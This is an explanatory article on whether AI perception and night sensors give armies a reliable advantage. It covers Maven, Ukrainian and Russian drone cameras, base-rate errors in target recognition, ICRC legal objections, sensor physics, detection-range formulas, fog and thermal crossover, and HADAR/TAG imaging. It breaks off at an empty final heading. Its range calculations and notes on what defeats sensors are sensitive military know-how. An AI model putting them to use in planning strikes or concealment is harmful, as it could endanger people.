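# Machine perception at night and in bad weather as a military advantage: the claims and the evidence on reliability

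## The claim that machines see better in the dark

Machine perception is the use of sensors and software to find and classify objects. Armed forces use it to search for vehicles, weapons and people in pictures from drones, aircraft, satellites and gun sights. Much of its military appeal lies in its use where human eyesight fails, such as at night or in fog, smoke and snow. A force that can find its enemy in these conditions while staying hidden can choose when to move and strike. Some engineers, officials and ethicists also argue that soldiers who know what is in front of them will kill fewer civilians, and fewer of their own side, by mistake.

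The two arguments share the premise that machines see better than people in the dark. Supporters of the premise rarely define "see," and how much of it the evidence supports depends on the definition.

### Sensors that work without daylight

An ordinary camera, like the eye, relies on visible light that objects reflect. At night there is too little of it, and a flash or searchlight would give away the camera's position, as a researcher explains in the U.S. Army's *Army develops face recognition technology that works in the dark* (2018). Military sensors work without daylight in several ways. An image intensifier, the device inside most night-vision goggles, amplifies faint visible and near-infrared light, so it still needs some moonlight, starlight or glow from a town. A thermal imager needs no such light because it detects the infrared radiation that objects themselves emit. Synthetic aperture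 radar (SAR) provides its own illumination. An aircraft or satellite sends out radio pulses along its flight path, and a computer combines the echoes into an image, by day or night and through cloud.

Each sensor's picture degrades in some weather or at some times of day, and none of the sensors produces an ordinary photograph. The U.S. Army researchers could capture a face in darkness well enough with a thermal camera, but their watch lists held only visible-light photographs, and the hard part was matching the thermal images to them.

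### Who makes the claim

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), gave six reasons why autonomous robots might one day behave more humanely in battle than soldiers do. One was that he expected the "eventual development" of sensors better suited to the battlefield than human senses, including electro-optics, synthetic aperture and wall-penetrating radar, and acoustic and seismic sensing. His other reasons have little to do with sensing. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It has no fear or anger. It need not share people's tendency under stress to distort new information to fit their existing beliefs, which Arkin thought was partly why the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It can combine information from more sources in less time, and it can report misconduct by the soldiers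 around it.

Arkin hedged the argument more than those who later used it tend to. He listed algorithms that can tell combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining", and the humanitarian conclusion depends on that ability. His evidence of human failure also has little to do with the senses. He cited a 2006 survey of US soldiers and Marines in Iraq in which about 10% reported mistreating noncombatants and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Those figures support his point about anger, but a better camera would not change them.

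In a later piece, *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin wrote that robots' sensors would probably cut "through the fog of war". The phrase is a metaphor for confusion and missing information, which a sharp picture of a dark street may not clear up. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, uses the same metaphor. It argues that commanders may not know that civilians are near a target, or may in good faith mistake them for fighters, especially when armed groups hide among the population. Software that picks out objects of interest from hours of drone video would free analysts for work that requires judgement, and could make commanders more aware of civilians, hospitals and cultural property.

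The working paper never mentions darkness. It comes closest in a passage on the Small Diameter Bomb II, a weapon then in development that finds its target with radar and infrared imaging and is accurate enough to use a small warhead. The paper's best historical case is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The case is good evidence for precise delivery, but it has no bearing on recognition because the pilots already knew where the bridge was and what it was.

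The bluntest version of this claim comes from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying AI to drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, quotes a key team member who told Manson about a friendly-fire incident he had witnessed in 2011. "An algorithm would never have taken that shot," he said, because it could have recognised patterns that the people involved missed. "The machine can't be worse than a human." He was talking about friendly fire, not about night. In a LinkedIn post, a team member wrote that the ten civilians killed by a US drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul would have lived if the military had had AI on its drone feeds sooner. Both remarks are guesses about events in which Maven's software played no part.

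A Google engineer who had opposed her company's work on Maven told Manson that "people always say it will save lives" and that "they don't really specify how." Kraus thinks this complaint, taken literally, is easy to dispute because software can spot civilians whom people overlook, but he considers the net effect on civilian deaths unclear.

Armed forces and manufacturers now make narrower claims, most of which come from people with a commercial interest. The US Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, trains target-recognition software on imagery from many environments so that the software can pick out hidden or camouflaged targets in degraded conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. The Californian company Deepnight says its software makes night-vision devices more sensitive to light. The Army and Air Force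 have tested it, most recently in April 2026 in Louisiana and Arizona, according to Shephard's *US military tests AI algorithm to support missions in low-light scenarios* (2026).

Ukrainian manufacturers have experience of a war in which drones routinely attack at night. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the drone and camera firms The Fourth Law and Odd Systems, says in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that a large lead in capability can make a force "10,000 times more effective", which is a figure of speech. He describes the product more modestly, as an onboard computer with simple image-recognition tools that takes over for the last 500 metres of the flight. The firm's night version adds a thermal camera, according to 24 Канал's *Работает ночью и в условиях РЭБ* (2026). Another manufacturer, DeViRo, says in Militarnyi's *Bulava Drone Receives New Camera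 with Thermal Imaging Channel* (2026) that a combined daylight and thermal camera lets its Bulava strike drone operate round the clock. Its technical director, Denys Chumachenko, was more restrained a year earlier in *DEVIRO’s "Bulava" becomes even deadlier* (2025), where he complained that people think of AI as "a kind of wizard", when on drones the term usually means some form of computer vision or automatic target identification.

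The Russian state corporation Rostec claims that its new drone cameras detect moving and stationary targets at any hour, and that neural networks in two of the models recognise objects automatically and reduce the operator's workload. According to the same announcement, in 360.ru's *Российские инженеры создали линейку «умных глаз» для беспилотников*, only some of the cameras have the infrared channel that makes observation in the dark possible. In Вести.ru's *Уникальный российский дрон "Велес" способен работать в сумерках*, a Russian drone officer praises a camera for working without thermal imaging. He tells state television that it works at dusk, when the enemy moves most.

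### Four claims in one

The statement that machines see better in the dark combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The sensor registers something that the eye cannot.
2. The software flags an object that a tired person misses.
3. The software gives that object its correct class.
4. Fewer people die wrongly as a result.

At two in the morning, a thermal imager can detect a warm, upright shape beside a road that the naked eye cannot see. An operator ten hours into a shift may overlook the shape, while software, which does not tire, may detect it and correctly label it a person. That person may be a soldier laying a mine, a farmer mending a pump or a wounded man waiting for help. A system can therefore see in the dark, avoid fatigue and recognize a person, yet still fail to tell which of these it has found.

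Most of the makers' statements are about the sensor. Rostec's remark about the operator's workload is a claim about noticing. So is Kraus's account of an American raid in which a Maven algorithm picked out someone in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. More than half of Maven's detections were wrong at the time. The Maven veteran who said "never have taken that shot" was making a claim about the outcome and took the earlier steps for granted.

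Armies distinguish detection (something is there), recognition (it is a tank) and identification (it is a T-72), each of which requires more detail than the one before. The Kurbas 256, a thermal camera that Odd Systems builds for strike drones, has a resolution of 256 by 192 pixels, according to Fakty's *Используют ли тепловизоры на FPV-дронах* (2026). That is about 49,000 pixels, compared with about two million in a high-definition video frame. At some distances, such an image can show that a vehicle is warm while its type can only be guessed. Even a correct identification may not establish whose vehicle it is, since Russia and Ukraine both field the T-72.

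Better sensors may not reduce the number of wrongful strikes, because that number also depends on how many strikes commanders order. If software halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong people, and commanders then ordered three times as many strikes, wrongful strikes would rise by half. Kraus raises the possibility that more efficient targeting could lead decision-makers to pursue more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk.

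### How software turns an image into a report

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. A detector is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes this grid and returns a set of boxes marking objects in the image, each with a label such as "truck" and a score between 0 and 1. To train the network, developers first collect thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around every object of interest and labeled its class. The network predicts boxes and labels for these images, and a training procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's internal weights to reduce the difference between its predictions and the human labels. The developers then freeze the weights, and the detector can be used on new images. Military users call this software automatic target recognition (ATR) when it is used to find military objects.

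The detector can only use labels from its training list, so it either fails to report an unfamiliar kind of object or labels it as something else. The user also has to choose a threshold, the score above which a box counts as a report. A lower threshold catches more real targets but lets through more mistakes.

A detector's recall is the share of real targets that it finds. Its precision is the share of its reports that are real targets; the rest are false alarms. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all objects in view that are targets, which the software does not control.

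In an invented example, a drone passes over 10,000 objects, of which 1% are targets. In good conditions, its detector finds 90% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other objects. In bad conditions, it finds only 60% of the targets and the false-alarm rate rises to 10%.

| Invented example, 10,000 objects | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets in view | 100 | 100 |
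| Targets found | 90 | 60 |
| Other objects in view | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 495 | 990 |
| Reports in all | 585 | 1,050 |
| Share of reports that are correct | about 15% | about 6% |

A detector that finds 90% of targets but also flags 5% of other objects is wrong in most of its reports when targets are rare, because false alarms outnumber correct detections. In good conditions, 15% of its reports are correct, and perfect recall would raise that share only to 17%. To make half the reports correct, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.9%. On a test range where half the objects are targets, the unimproved detector would reach a precision of 95%. A manufacturer could truthfully quote that figure, but it would be a poor guide to the detector's precision over a town, where targets are much rarer.

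A person can remove many of the errors by actually checking each report. Kraus reports that one officer who worked with Maven described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." People also miss objects and raise false alarms, so the claim that a machine "can't be worse than a human" requires recall and false-alarm rates for both on the same scenes. Neither Arkin nor the US working paper provides these figures.

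The change of columns in the table is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Nightfall can cause such a shift, especially for a detector trained on daylight photographs. A new country, an unfamiliar vehicle, a higher flight path or new camouflage paint can also cause one in daylight, so a detector's failure in the field may have nothing to do with darkness.

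### The legal objection

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, raises an objection that would apply even to a detector with perfect recall and no false alarms. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) deals with weapons that, once activated, select and strike targets without further human intervention. Such a weapon fires when its sensor data match a "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature, or speed of a type of military vehicle. But the law permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and whether a person or object qualifies often depends on conduct and circumstances that have no fixed signature.

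A soldier who surrenders or lies wounded is no longer a lawful target. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. A house or a bridge becomes a military objective through its use or intended use, and may later cease to be one. In each case the legal status can change while the heat signature stays the same. The ICRC concludes that these judgements need a human who knows the context, and that users of autonomous weapons must assess the lawfulness of every possible strike before they switch the weapon on. It treats sensor accuracy as critical, but a better night sensor meets only that requirement. The target profile must also correspond to a military objective, the software must work reliably, and the strike must land where it should.

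The objection is strongest where the targets are people, or civilian objects that may have a military use. It is much weaker for warships, military radars and incoming missiles, which are military by nature and which, the ICRC notes, are the usual targets of autonomous weapons today. Once a warship has been correctly identified, the main remaining question is which civilians are nearby. In such cases a sensor that shows more could protect people, much as the United States argued. The ICRC also leaves decision-support software out of its analysis. With a tool like Maven, a person still approves the target and can, at least in principle, ask what the picture doesn't show.

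Arkin has a partial answer, because he never promised perfection, only fewer errors than soldiers make. He argues that a robot that met this standard would save lives, whatever it failed to understand. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, accepts in *Robots and respect* that the ethical case for autonomous targeting is stronger than its opponents usually admit in narrowly restricted settings, where legitimate targets are easier to tell apart. But he points out that being "better than humans" justifies the weapon only if one judges conduct essentially by its results, which many moral philosophers do not. Arkin's standard has the merit of being partly testable, because researchers can show soldiers and software the same scenes in the same darkness and count the mistakes each makes.

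## What physics lets a sensor see at night and in bad weather

Physics gives good support to the first of the four claims, that a sensor can register something the eye cannot. Bad weather is harder to overcome than darkness because fog, rain, smoke and dust scatter or absorb radiation between the object and the sensor.

### What each sensor measures

An image intensifier gathers faint light through a lens, turns it into electrons, multiplies them and sends them onto a glowing screen. Its picture gets noisier as the light fades because photons, the particles of light, reach a pixel at random, and their number typically varies by about its square root. A pixel that should collect 10,000 photons is off by about 1%, while one that should collect 100 is off by about 10%, which appears on the screen as grain. A longer exposure gathers more photons, but Chen and Perona (2016) point out in *Seeing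 into Darkness* that this becomes slow. If an ordinary exposure takes 30 milliseconds, a scene a hundred times darker needs three seconds, and a moving vehicle will blur.

The range of a device that gathers ambient light depends on how much light the night sky provides. Das and Singh, in *Performance Modelling of Electro-optical Devices for Military Target Acquisition*, calculated that the unaided eye can detect a tank at about 1,500 m under a full moon but only 200 m by starlight. Gathering light through an 80 mm opening raised the calculated ranges to 2,500 m and 500 m. Cloud can block moonlight and starlight, according to the US Army manual *Battlefield Weather Effects*.

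A short-wave infrared camera also relies on reflected light, at wavelengths of roughly 1.4 to 3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Its pictures are about as detailed as black-and-white photographs, according to *A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets* (2022). At night it needs moonlight, the faint glow of the upper atmosphere or an infrared lamp. An enemy with a similar camera can see the lamp.

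A thermal imager works without visible light because objects at everyday temperatures emit infrared radiation, most strongly near 10 micrometres. The imager maps differences in this radiation. A tank stands out because its engine or sun-warmed hull emits more than the ground around it, but painted markings at the same temperature as the hull usually disappear. *Universal computational thermal imaging overcoming the ghosting effect* (2026) includes a thermal image of a face in pitch darkness that shows the contours but barely the expression. The paper's software then partly recovers the expression. Window glass blocks long-wave infrared, so an imager pointed at a car shows the temperature of the windscreen and not the people behind it.

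Lidar and radar supply their own illumination. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times each echo to find the distance to one point on a surface. Radar does the same with radio waves, whose wavelengths of a few centimetres are thousands of times the size of a fog droplet. Fog and cloud usually weaken radio waves very little, although the loss can matter well above 10 gigahertz (a wavelength of 3 cm), according to *Impact of atmospheric impairments on mmWave based outdoor communication* (2018).

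Synthetic aperture radar images are grainy because of an effect called speckle. Each pixel combines echoes from many small reflectors, such as stones and leaves, and these echoes reinforce or cancel each other depending on the reflectors' exact positions. Even a uniform field looks grainy as a result, and a small vehicle can be hard to pick out. Lidar and radar also both transmit, which can reveal where the sensor is.

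| Sensor | What it measures | Why it works in the dark | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image intensifier | Reflected visible and near-infrared light | Amplifies moonlight, starlight and the glow of towns | Overcast nights and unlit interiors; fog, smoke, dust |
| Short-wave infrared camera | Reflected light at about 1.4 to 3 micrometres | Uses moonlight, the glow of the upper atmosphere or an infrared lamp | Lack of ambient light if it has no lamp; thick fog, dust |
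| Thermal imager | Infrared radiation that objects emit | Needs no light | Thermal crossover; rain-soaked surfaces at nearly one temperature; glass; some fogs |
| Lidar | Delay and strength of laser echoes | Supplies its own light | Fog, smoke, dust; wet surfaces that reflect the beam away |
| Synthetic aperture radar | Strength and timing of radio echoes | Supplies its own radio waves | Speckle; strong echoes from nearby objects; heavy rain at high frequencies |

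### Thermal crossover

A thermal imager shows differences in emitted radiation, so an object fades from the image when it and its background emit equally. This is called thermal crossover. A steel bridge over a river, for example, warms quickly in the morning and cools quickly in the evening, while the water's temperature hardly changes. Twice a day the bridge reaches the same temperature as the water and disappears from the image, then reappears with the contrast reversed. The *Caltech Aerial RGB-Thermal Dataset in the Wild* (2024) includes two thermal images of the same stretch of coast at Duck, North Carolina, taken at different times of day. The land is brighter than the water in one and darker in the other. For software trained on only one of these conditions, the other would be a distribution shift.

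Warm ground can also hide people from thermal sensors. *WiSARD* (2023), a collection of drone images for wilderness rescue, includes a coastal scene in which a thermal-only detector missed people on rocks entirely, while a visible-light detector found them with high confidence. In another scene, the thermal detector found a person partly hidden by vegetation whom the visible-light detector missed.

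In *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018), researchers flew thermal drones over people playing poachers. On the best flights, all in the morning, an algorithm found 77%, 81% and 100% of them. The flights were few and the hiding places differed, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of temperature. Temperature is still a plausible explanation, since sunlit ground can stay close to body temperature for several hours after noon.

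A thermal imager can have more difficulty on a hot afternoon than in the middle of the night. *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (2022) describes tests with a drone above a highway in northern Virginia. Detectors that used only thermal images did poorly at noon, probably because of the warm asphalt and the camera's low resolution. Just after sunset, the asphalt was still causing thermal crossover, in which objects and their background appear about equally warm and are hard to tell apart.

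### How much detail each level of seeing requires

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, had observers look through image intensifiers at military targets and at patterns of dark and light bars. He related each viewing task to the finest pattern the observers could resolve. A line pair is one dark bar and one light bar, and the more line pairs an observer can resolve across a target, the more detail the observer sees.

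*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) reports that Johnson's observers needed 1.0 ± 0.25 line pairs for a 50% chance of detection, 4.0 ± 0.8 for recognition and 6.4 ± 1.5 for identification. Johnson usually counted line pairs across the target's smallest dimension, which is the height of a vehicle or the width of a person.

Army researchers later added a curve for other probabilities:

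P = (N/N50)^E / (1 + (N/N50)^E), with E = 2.7 + 0.7(N/N50)

P is the chance of success, N is the number of line pairs the observer can resolve across the target, and N50 is the value of N that gives a 50% chance of success.

A camera pixel that covers 0.1 milliradian spans 10 cm at a distance of 1 km. A line pair needs at least two pixels, or 20 cm at that distance, so 11.5 line pairs fit into the height of a 2.3 m vehicle. The number is inversely proportional to distance. If the air has no effect, the chance of success is 50% at about 11.5 km for detection, 2.9 km for recognition and 1.8 km for identification.

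| Distance | Line pairs on target | Detection | Recognition | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 km | 6.4 | over 99% | 86% | 50% |
| 2.9 km | 4.0 | over 99% | 50% | 18% |
| 3.6 km | 3.2 | over 99% | 32% | 11% |
| 5 km | 2.3 | 97% | 15% | 5% |
| 11.5 km | 1.0 | 50% | 2% | under 1% |

A night sensor therefore shows objects far beyond the range at which an observer can tell what they are. At 3.6 km, an observer will almost certainly detect this vehicle, but has only a one-in-three chance of recognising it as a tank and an 11% chance of identifying its type. A longer lens extends all three ranges but narrows the view, and detection still reaches 6.4 times as far as identification.

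Small cameras reach the same limits at much shorter range. If the 256-pixel-wide Kurbas camera had a lens with a 50-degree view (an assumed figure), it would detect the vehicle at about 340 m and identify it at about 50 m. A person is harder to see than a vehicle. The better camera in the worked example would detect a person half a metre wide at 2.5 km and recognise the shape as a person at roughly 600 m.

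FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, says in its guide *Target Recognition and Classification* that these cameras cannot really determine a person's identity, so for marine use it replaces "identification" with the classification of human activity. The guide also counts a single hot pixel as detection. By that definition, the camera in the example would detect the vehicle at 23 km, twice the distance that Johnson's criterion gives.

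### What the Johnson criteria leave out

Johnson's numbers are averages over observers, vehicles and viewing angles. *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001), a review by the Army's night-vision laboratory, acknowledges that the model cannot give the odds of telling one specific vehicle from another. Its example is an Iraqi T-72, which is much harder to distinguish from an Egyptian T-62 than from an Egyptian M60 because the two Soviet-designed tanks look alike.

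Detecting a target also takes more resolution when the background is cluttered. In a 1983 study that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, observers needed 0.5 line pairs to detect a target in a plain scene and 2.5 in a cluttered one, which would cut the detection range of the camera above from 23 km to 4.6 km. The requirement also depends on the kind of image. In a 2003 test with tanks, observers needed 7.5 line pairs in visible images and 11.5 in infrared ones, possibly because infrared images lack details such as paint colour. If identifying the vehicle in the example took 11.5 line pairs, the range would drop from 1.8 km to 1 km.

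The curve also does not account for false alarms. According to Ratches and colleagues, the experimenters in the field exercises behind it told observers to respond only when they were very confident, which kept false alarms extremely low. An operator who must report every suspicious shape is doing a different task. Recognition software is too, and it need not follow a curve fitted to people, although it is limited to the same pixels.

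In 2004 Army researchers proposed replacing the Johnson criteria with the targeting task performance (TTP) metric. *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance* (Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers, 2004) called the criteria "fundamentally flawed" because they consider only the finest pattern an observer can resolve. Two cameras may have the same limit while one shows coarser patterns with much better contrast. Johnson's method gives both cameras the same range, even though the higher-contrast picture is easier to read.

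The TTP metric adds up the useful contrast at every level of detail:

V = (√A / R) × ∫ √(C / CTF(ξ)) dξ

A is the target's area, R its distance and C its contrast with the background. CTF(ξ) is the lowest contrast at which an observer using the device can see bars of fineness ξ, and the sum covers only the bars that the observer can see. V replaces N in a similar probability curve, with an exponent of 1.51 + 0.24(V/V50). This curve is less steep than Johnson's curve for identification. If the air has no effect, the chance of success at twice the 50% range is about 24%, compared with 11% under Johnson's curve.

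The method is more accurate than Johnson's rule of thumb but less simple, because V50 has no standard value and researchers must measure it for the task and the set of targets. *Guidance on methods and parameters for Army target acquisition models* (Teaney, Reynolds and O'Connor, 2007) describes experiments in which the Army measured V50 for recognition and identification.

### What the air takes away

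The worked ranges ignored the atmosphere. In uniform air, the share of radiation that gets through is

T = exp(-aR)

where R is the distance and a is the attenuation coefficient, which is larger in thicker fog or smoke. The loss compounds, so if half the signal survives the first kilometre, a quarter survives two and an eighth survives three.

Das and Singh applied this formula to a tank 1.25°C warmer than its background, with a coefficient of 1.071 per kilometre. They call these conditions clear, although at that value each kilometre of air removes about two-thirds of the remaining signal. The tank appears 0.43°C warmer than its background from 1 km away, and only 0.05°C warmer from 3 km. A sensor needs a larger temperature difference to pick up fine patterns than coarse ones, so at a given distance haze hides the tank's details before it hides the warm blob.

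Infrared gets through some fogs and not others because their droplets differ in size. Droplets much smaller than the wavelength scatter little radiation, while those of similar size or larger scatter much more. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a test chamber in France that produces two kinds of fog. Its radiation fog, the kind that forms over land on clear, cold nights, has droplets averaging 2 micrometres across. Its advection fog, the kind that forms when moist air drifts over a colder surface, has droplets averaging 6 micrometres.

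The droplets in valley fog and the larger ones in sea fog are both big compared with the wavelength of visible light, about half a micrometre, so an ordinary camera can't see through either fog. Long-wave infrared, at around 10 micrometres, gets through valley fog fairly well, but the larger droplets in sea fog block much more of it. A thermal imager that works in valley fog may therefore fail in sea fog that looks no thicker.

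Visibility is therefore a poor guide to what a sensor can do. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) reports that simulated lidar returned fewer points, and a less accurate picture of the scene, when the researchers calculated attenuation from visibility alone than when they used the sizes of the droplets. Sjaardema and colleagues complain that military research often refers to "heavy fog" without defining the number and size of its particles.

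Rain usually weakens light less than fog does because its water is in relatively few large drops, with more clear space between them. *Free-Space Quantum Key Distribution* (2016), which covers laser links through open air, gives a diameter of 200 to 2,000 micrometres for raindrops in light to moderate rain. Rain can still spoil a thermal image by wetting everything and evening out the temperatures.

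Long-wave infrared works better than mid-wave in smoke, according to *A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets*, but mid-wave usually passes through the atmosphere better over distances of 10 km or more. The choice of camera therefore depends partly on the weather expected.

### Predicted ranges and measured ones

Das and Singh estimate that an average thermal imager can recognise a tank at about 3,500 m in clear weather and 2,000 m in poor weather, a loss of just over 40%. They calculated these figures from equations rather than measuring them in a trial, and they do not define "poor", so the figures are best read as an illustration of how much weather can reduce range.

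The best test of such predictions used thermal images from a NATO field trial at Mourmelon, France, in the summer of 1990. In *Target Acquisition*, Valeton and Bijl (1994) used the images to test TARGAC, a US Army computer model that predicts recognition range from weather, target and camera data. They showed 24 observers a total of 811 images, each containing one vehicle between 1 and 4 km away. The observers had to recognise or identify the vehicle but did not have to search for it. They recognised some vehicles at 4 km and failed to recognise others at 1 km.

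On average, the observers recognised vehicles at 1.8 times the distance that TARGAC predicted. A constant error would be easy to correct, but the ratio varied from 0.9 to 3.6 in 95% of cases, so a predicted range of 2 km could mean an actual range of anywhere from 1.8 to 7.2 km. A newer version of the Army's model, based on resolution in two dimensions, reduced the average error to a factor of about 1.3 but did not narrow the spread. Valeton and Bijl attribute the differences to factors the model left out, including the structure of the vehicle, the terrain and the observers' thinking.

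The result fits poorly with the claim by Ratches and colleagues that the laboratory's early model predicted field ranges to within about 20%. This may be partly because they were describing a tool for comparing cameras across many targets and observers, and averages hide the differences between individual vehicles.

Neither result covers bad weather well. The three weeks at Mourmelon were hot, dry and almost unchanging, so the trial could not test the effect of weather. Ratches and colleagues cite experiments in which the model's predictions became more optimistic as the image became noisier, and infer that the model overstates performance in poor weather and battlefield smoke. If this kind of model understates ranges in clear air and overstates them in bad weather, the real drop in recognition range may be steeper than the drop from 3,500 m to 2,000 m.

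Valeton and Bijl proposed that the model report a 95% interval with every predicted range. FLIR says that most manufacturers base their advertised ranges on a mathematical model, and that it checks its own marine cameras in real conditions. A buyer given a single range for recognition at night should ask which target, background and weather the manufacturer assumed.

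## Software that makes dark scenes look lit

Thermal images lack much of the surface detail that helps an observer identify an object. Developers try to recover that detail with software in two ways. Some split the infrared radiation into many bands, so that the sensor records more about the scene, and then calculate the detail from the measurements. Others train a neural network to turn ordinary dark or noisy images into bright, clean ones. Both approaches can produce images that look like daylight, but the second relies more on what scenes usually look like.

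### Why thermal images look washed out

The radiation that a thermal imager receives from a surface has two parts:

S = eB(T) + (1 − e)X

S is the total radiation leaving a surface in a given infrared band. B(T) is the radiation a perfect emitter would give off at temperature T, and e, the emissivity, is the fraction of B(T) that the actual material emits. X is the radiation that reaches the surface from its surroundings, such as the sky, the ground and nearby walls. The surface reflects the fraction 1 − e of X.

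The fine shape of a surface appears mainly in X, the infrared it reflects from its surroundings. A fold in a coat that faces upward reflects the cold sky, while one that faces downward reflects the warmer ground. A daylight photograph also shows folds through reflected sunlight, but the coat emits no visible light of its own. In the infrared, the coat's own emission swamps the reflections. In *Why are thermal images blurry*, Bao, Jape and colleagues (2023) compare this to a light bulb whose printed text is unreadable while the bulb is on. They simulated snow, grass and sand through optical and thermal cameras with the same resolution and noise. Only the optical images showed the texture, so a sharper thermal camera would not have solved the problem.

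Three invented surfaces show why one reading cannot separate the unknowns:

| Surface | e | B(T) | X | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 100 | 60 | 98 |
| About 0.6°C cooler, with warmer surroundings | 0.95 | 99 | 79 | 98 |
| Different material, with warmer surroundings | 0.90 | 100 | 80 | 98 |

All three look identical in an image that records only S. Increasing the contrast does not help, because it exaggerates differences between pixels whatever their cause. In simulations by Bao and colleagues, a standard contrast-enhancement method failed to recover the shape of surfaces whose temperature varied.

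### HADAR

Heat-assisted detection and ranging (HADAR), which Fanglin Bao, Zubin Jacob and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2023, separates the three unknowns in four steps:

1. A camera records the scene in many infrared bands. The first prototype was a thermal camera with ten filters, according to Vision Systems Design's *Thermal Ranging Technique Delivers Detailed Images* (2023). A second one recorded 256 bands.
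2. The researchers compile a library of materials, with the emissivity of each material in every band.
3. For each pixel, software finds the temperature, library material and mix of surroundings that best reproduce the measured radiation. A neural network trained on simulated and real scenes can also do this.
4. The software displays material as hue, temperature as colour intensity and texture as brightness.

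Adding more bands is not enough on its own, because each band adds an unknown (the material's emissivity in that band) as well as a reading. The library solves this because choosing "concrete" fixes the emissivity in every band at once.

The daylight colours in a HADAR image are labels rather than measurements of visible colour. The researchers chose green for grass and blue for water, so a green field means that the software classified those pixels as grass.

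*Splitting Infrared Signals Could Improve Robots' Night Sight*, in Optics and Photonics News, reports that the ten-filter prototype imaged a person in front of a car and cut the error in estimated distance about a hundredfold compared with ordinary thermal imaging. It also reports that the 256-band system judged distances at night almost as accurately as a pair of colour cameras does by day. In a night scene with a black car, a person and a life-size cardboard cutout of Albert Einstein, only HADAR both imaged the car and distinguished the person from the cutout. An optical camera and a sparse lidar could not tell the two figures apart.

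Purdue University's announcement, *Purdue thermal imaging innovation allows AI to see through pitch darkness*, compares the result to "broad daylight". The tests support that comparison for distance and surface texture in a few scenes, but they do not measure how often the system would classify people or vehicles correctly across many scenes. Ten of the eleven scenes in the team's original public database are simulated, and the real one has four frames. The Einstein test also relied on a difference in material, so it does not show that the system could tell a soldier from a farmer if both were wearing cotton.

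In a commentary that Optics and Photonics News summarises, two outside scientists pointed out that the 256-band imager cost over $1 million. They also warned that it needs continual calibration and that changes in the environment can hamper identification. The sensor took about a second to make each image, while Bao said self-driving cars need 30 to 60 a second.

A further problem is that HADAR ignores the radiation that the air between object and sensor absorbs and emits, according to *Absorption-Based, Passive Range Imaging from Hyperspectral Thermal Measurements* (2023). This matters little for a nearby car, but a kilometre of haze can remove most of the signal and add radiation of its own. *HADAR-Based Thermal Infrared Hyperspectral Image Restoration* (2026) cautions that even a slight change that seems to improve the image can produce the wrong combination of temperature, material and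 texture when several combinations fit the data almost equally well.

### TAG

The material library is a weak point outdoors, where nobody can list every material in advance. The software must assign an unlisted material to an existing entry. Even a listed material may not match its entry, because emissivity varies across a surface and with the viewing angle. *Universal computational thermal imaging overcoming the ghosting effect*, a 2026 paper co-written by Bao, shows that when the variation within one material exceeds the difference between two, HADAR sorts parts of the same surface into different materials and draws sharp boundaries that do not exist.

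The paper's method, thermal anti-ghosting (TAG), replaces the library with the assumption that emissivity changes smoothly from one infrared band to the next. The software represents each pixel's emissivity as a flexible curve with values between 0 and 1. It then searches for the temperature, curve and texture that best fit the measurements, with a penalty for sharp bends in the curve. The penalty helps because a wrong temperature or texture can leave traces of the sky's uneven spectrum in the calculated emissivity.

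The researchers tested TAG on human faces outdoors in Wuhan, in clear, dry weather and at the camera's minimum focusing distance. They also measured the radiation from the sky and the ground. For one man and one woman, they compared TAG images with ordinary thermal images using four statistics. One statistic, the average gradient, measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. It rose from 0.476 to 1.916 for the man and from 1.329 to 4.157 for the woman. These figures show that the TAG images contain more detail, but not that the detail is correct, because random noise would also raise the average gradient.

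Tests with other software come closer to measuring usefulness. An AI program first coloured the images. Standard tools then placed a 468-point mesh on the TAG faces and labelled their expressions, but failed on the ordinary thermal images. The main text does not report how many faces the researchers tried or how often the tools mislabelled expressions.

The evidence for TAG in open country consists of selected examples. The researchers ran it on Invisible Headlights, a dataset of off-road infrared scenes from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and show images in which roads, water and trees are much clearer by day and by night. They omit most of the results "for brevity" and give no error rate for these scenes in the main text. They also do not compare TAG numerically with HADAR because, they say, HADAR needs the user's input.

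The paper also claims that success on a winter night, when the signal from the sky is near its weakest, "guarantees the year-round operational reliability" of the method. That goes too far, because TAG recovers shape from the difference between the sky's radiation and the ground's, and low cloud or fog can make the two nearly equal. The faces were nearby and under a cloudless sky, so the tests provide little evidence of how the method performs in bad weather.

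### What processing can and cannot add

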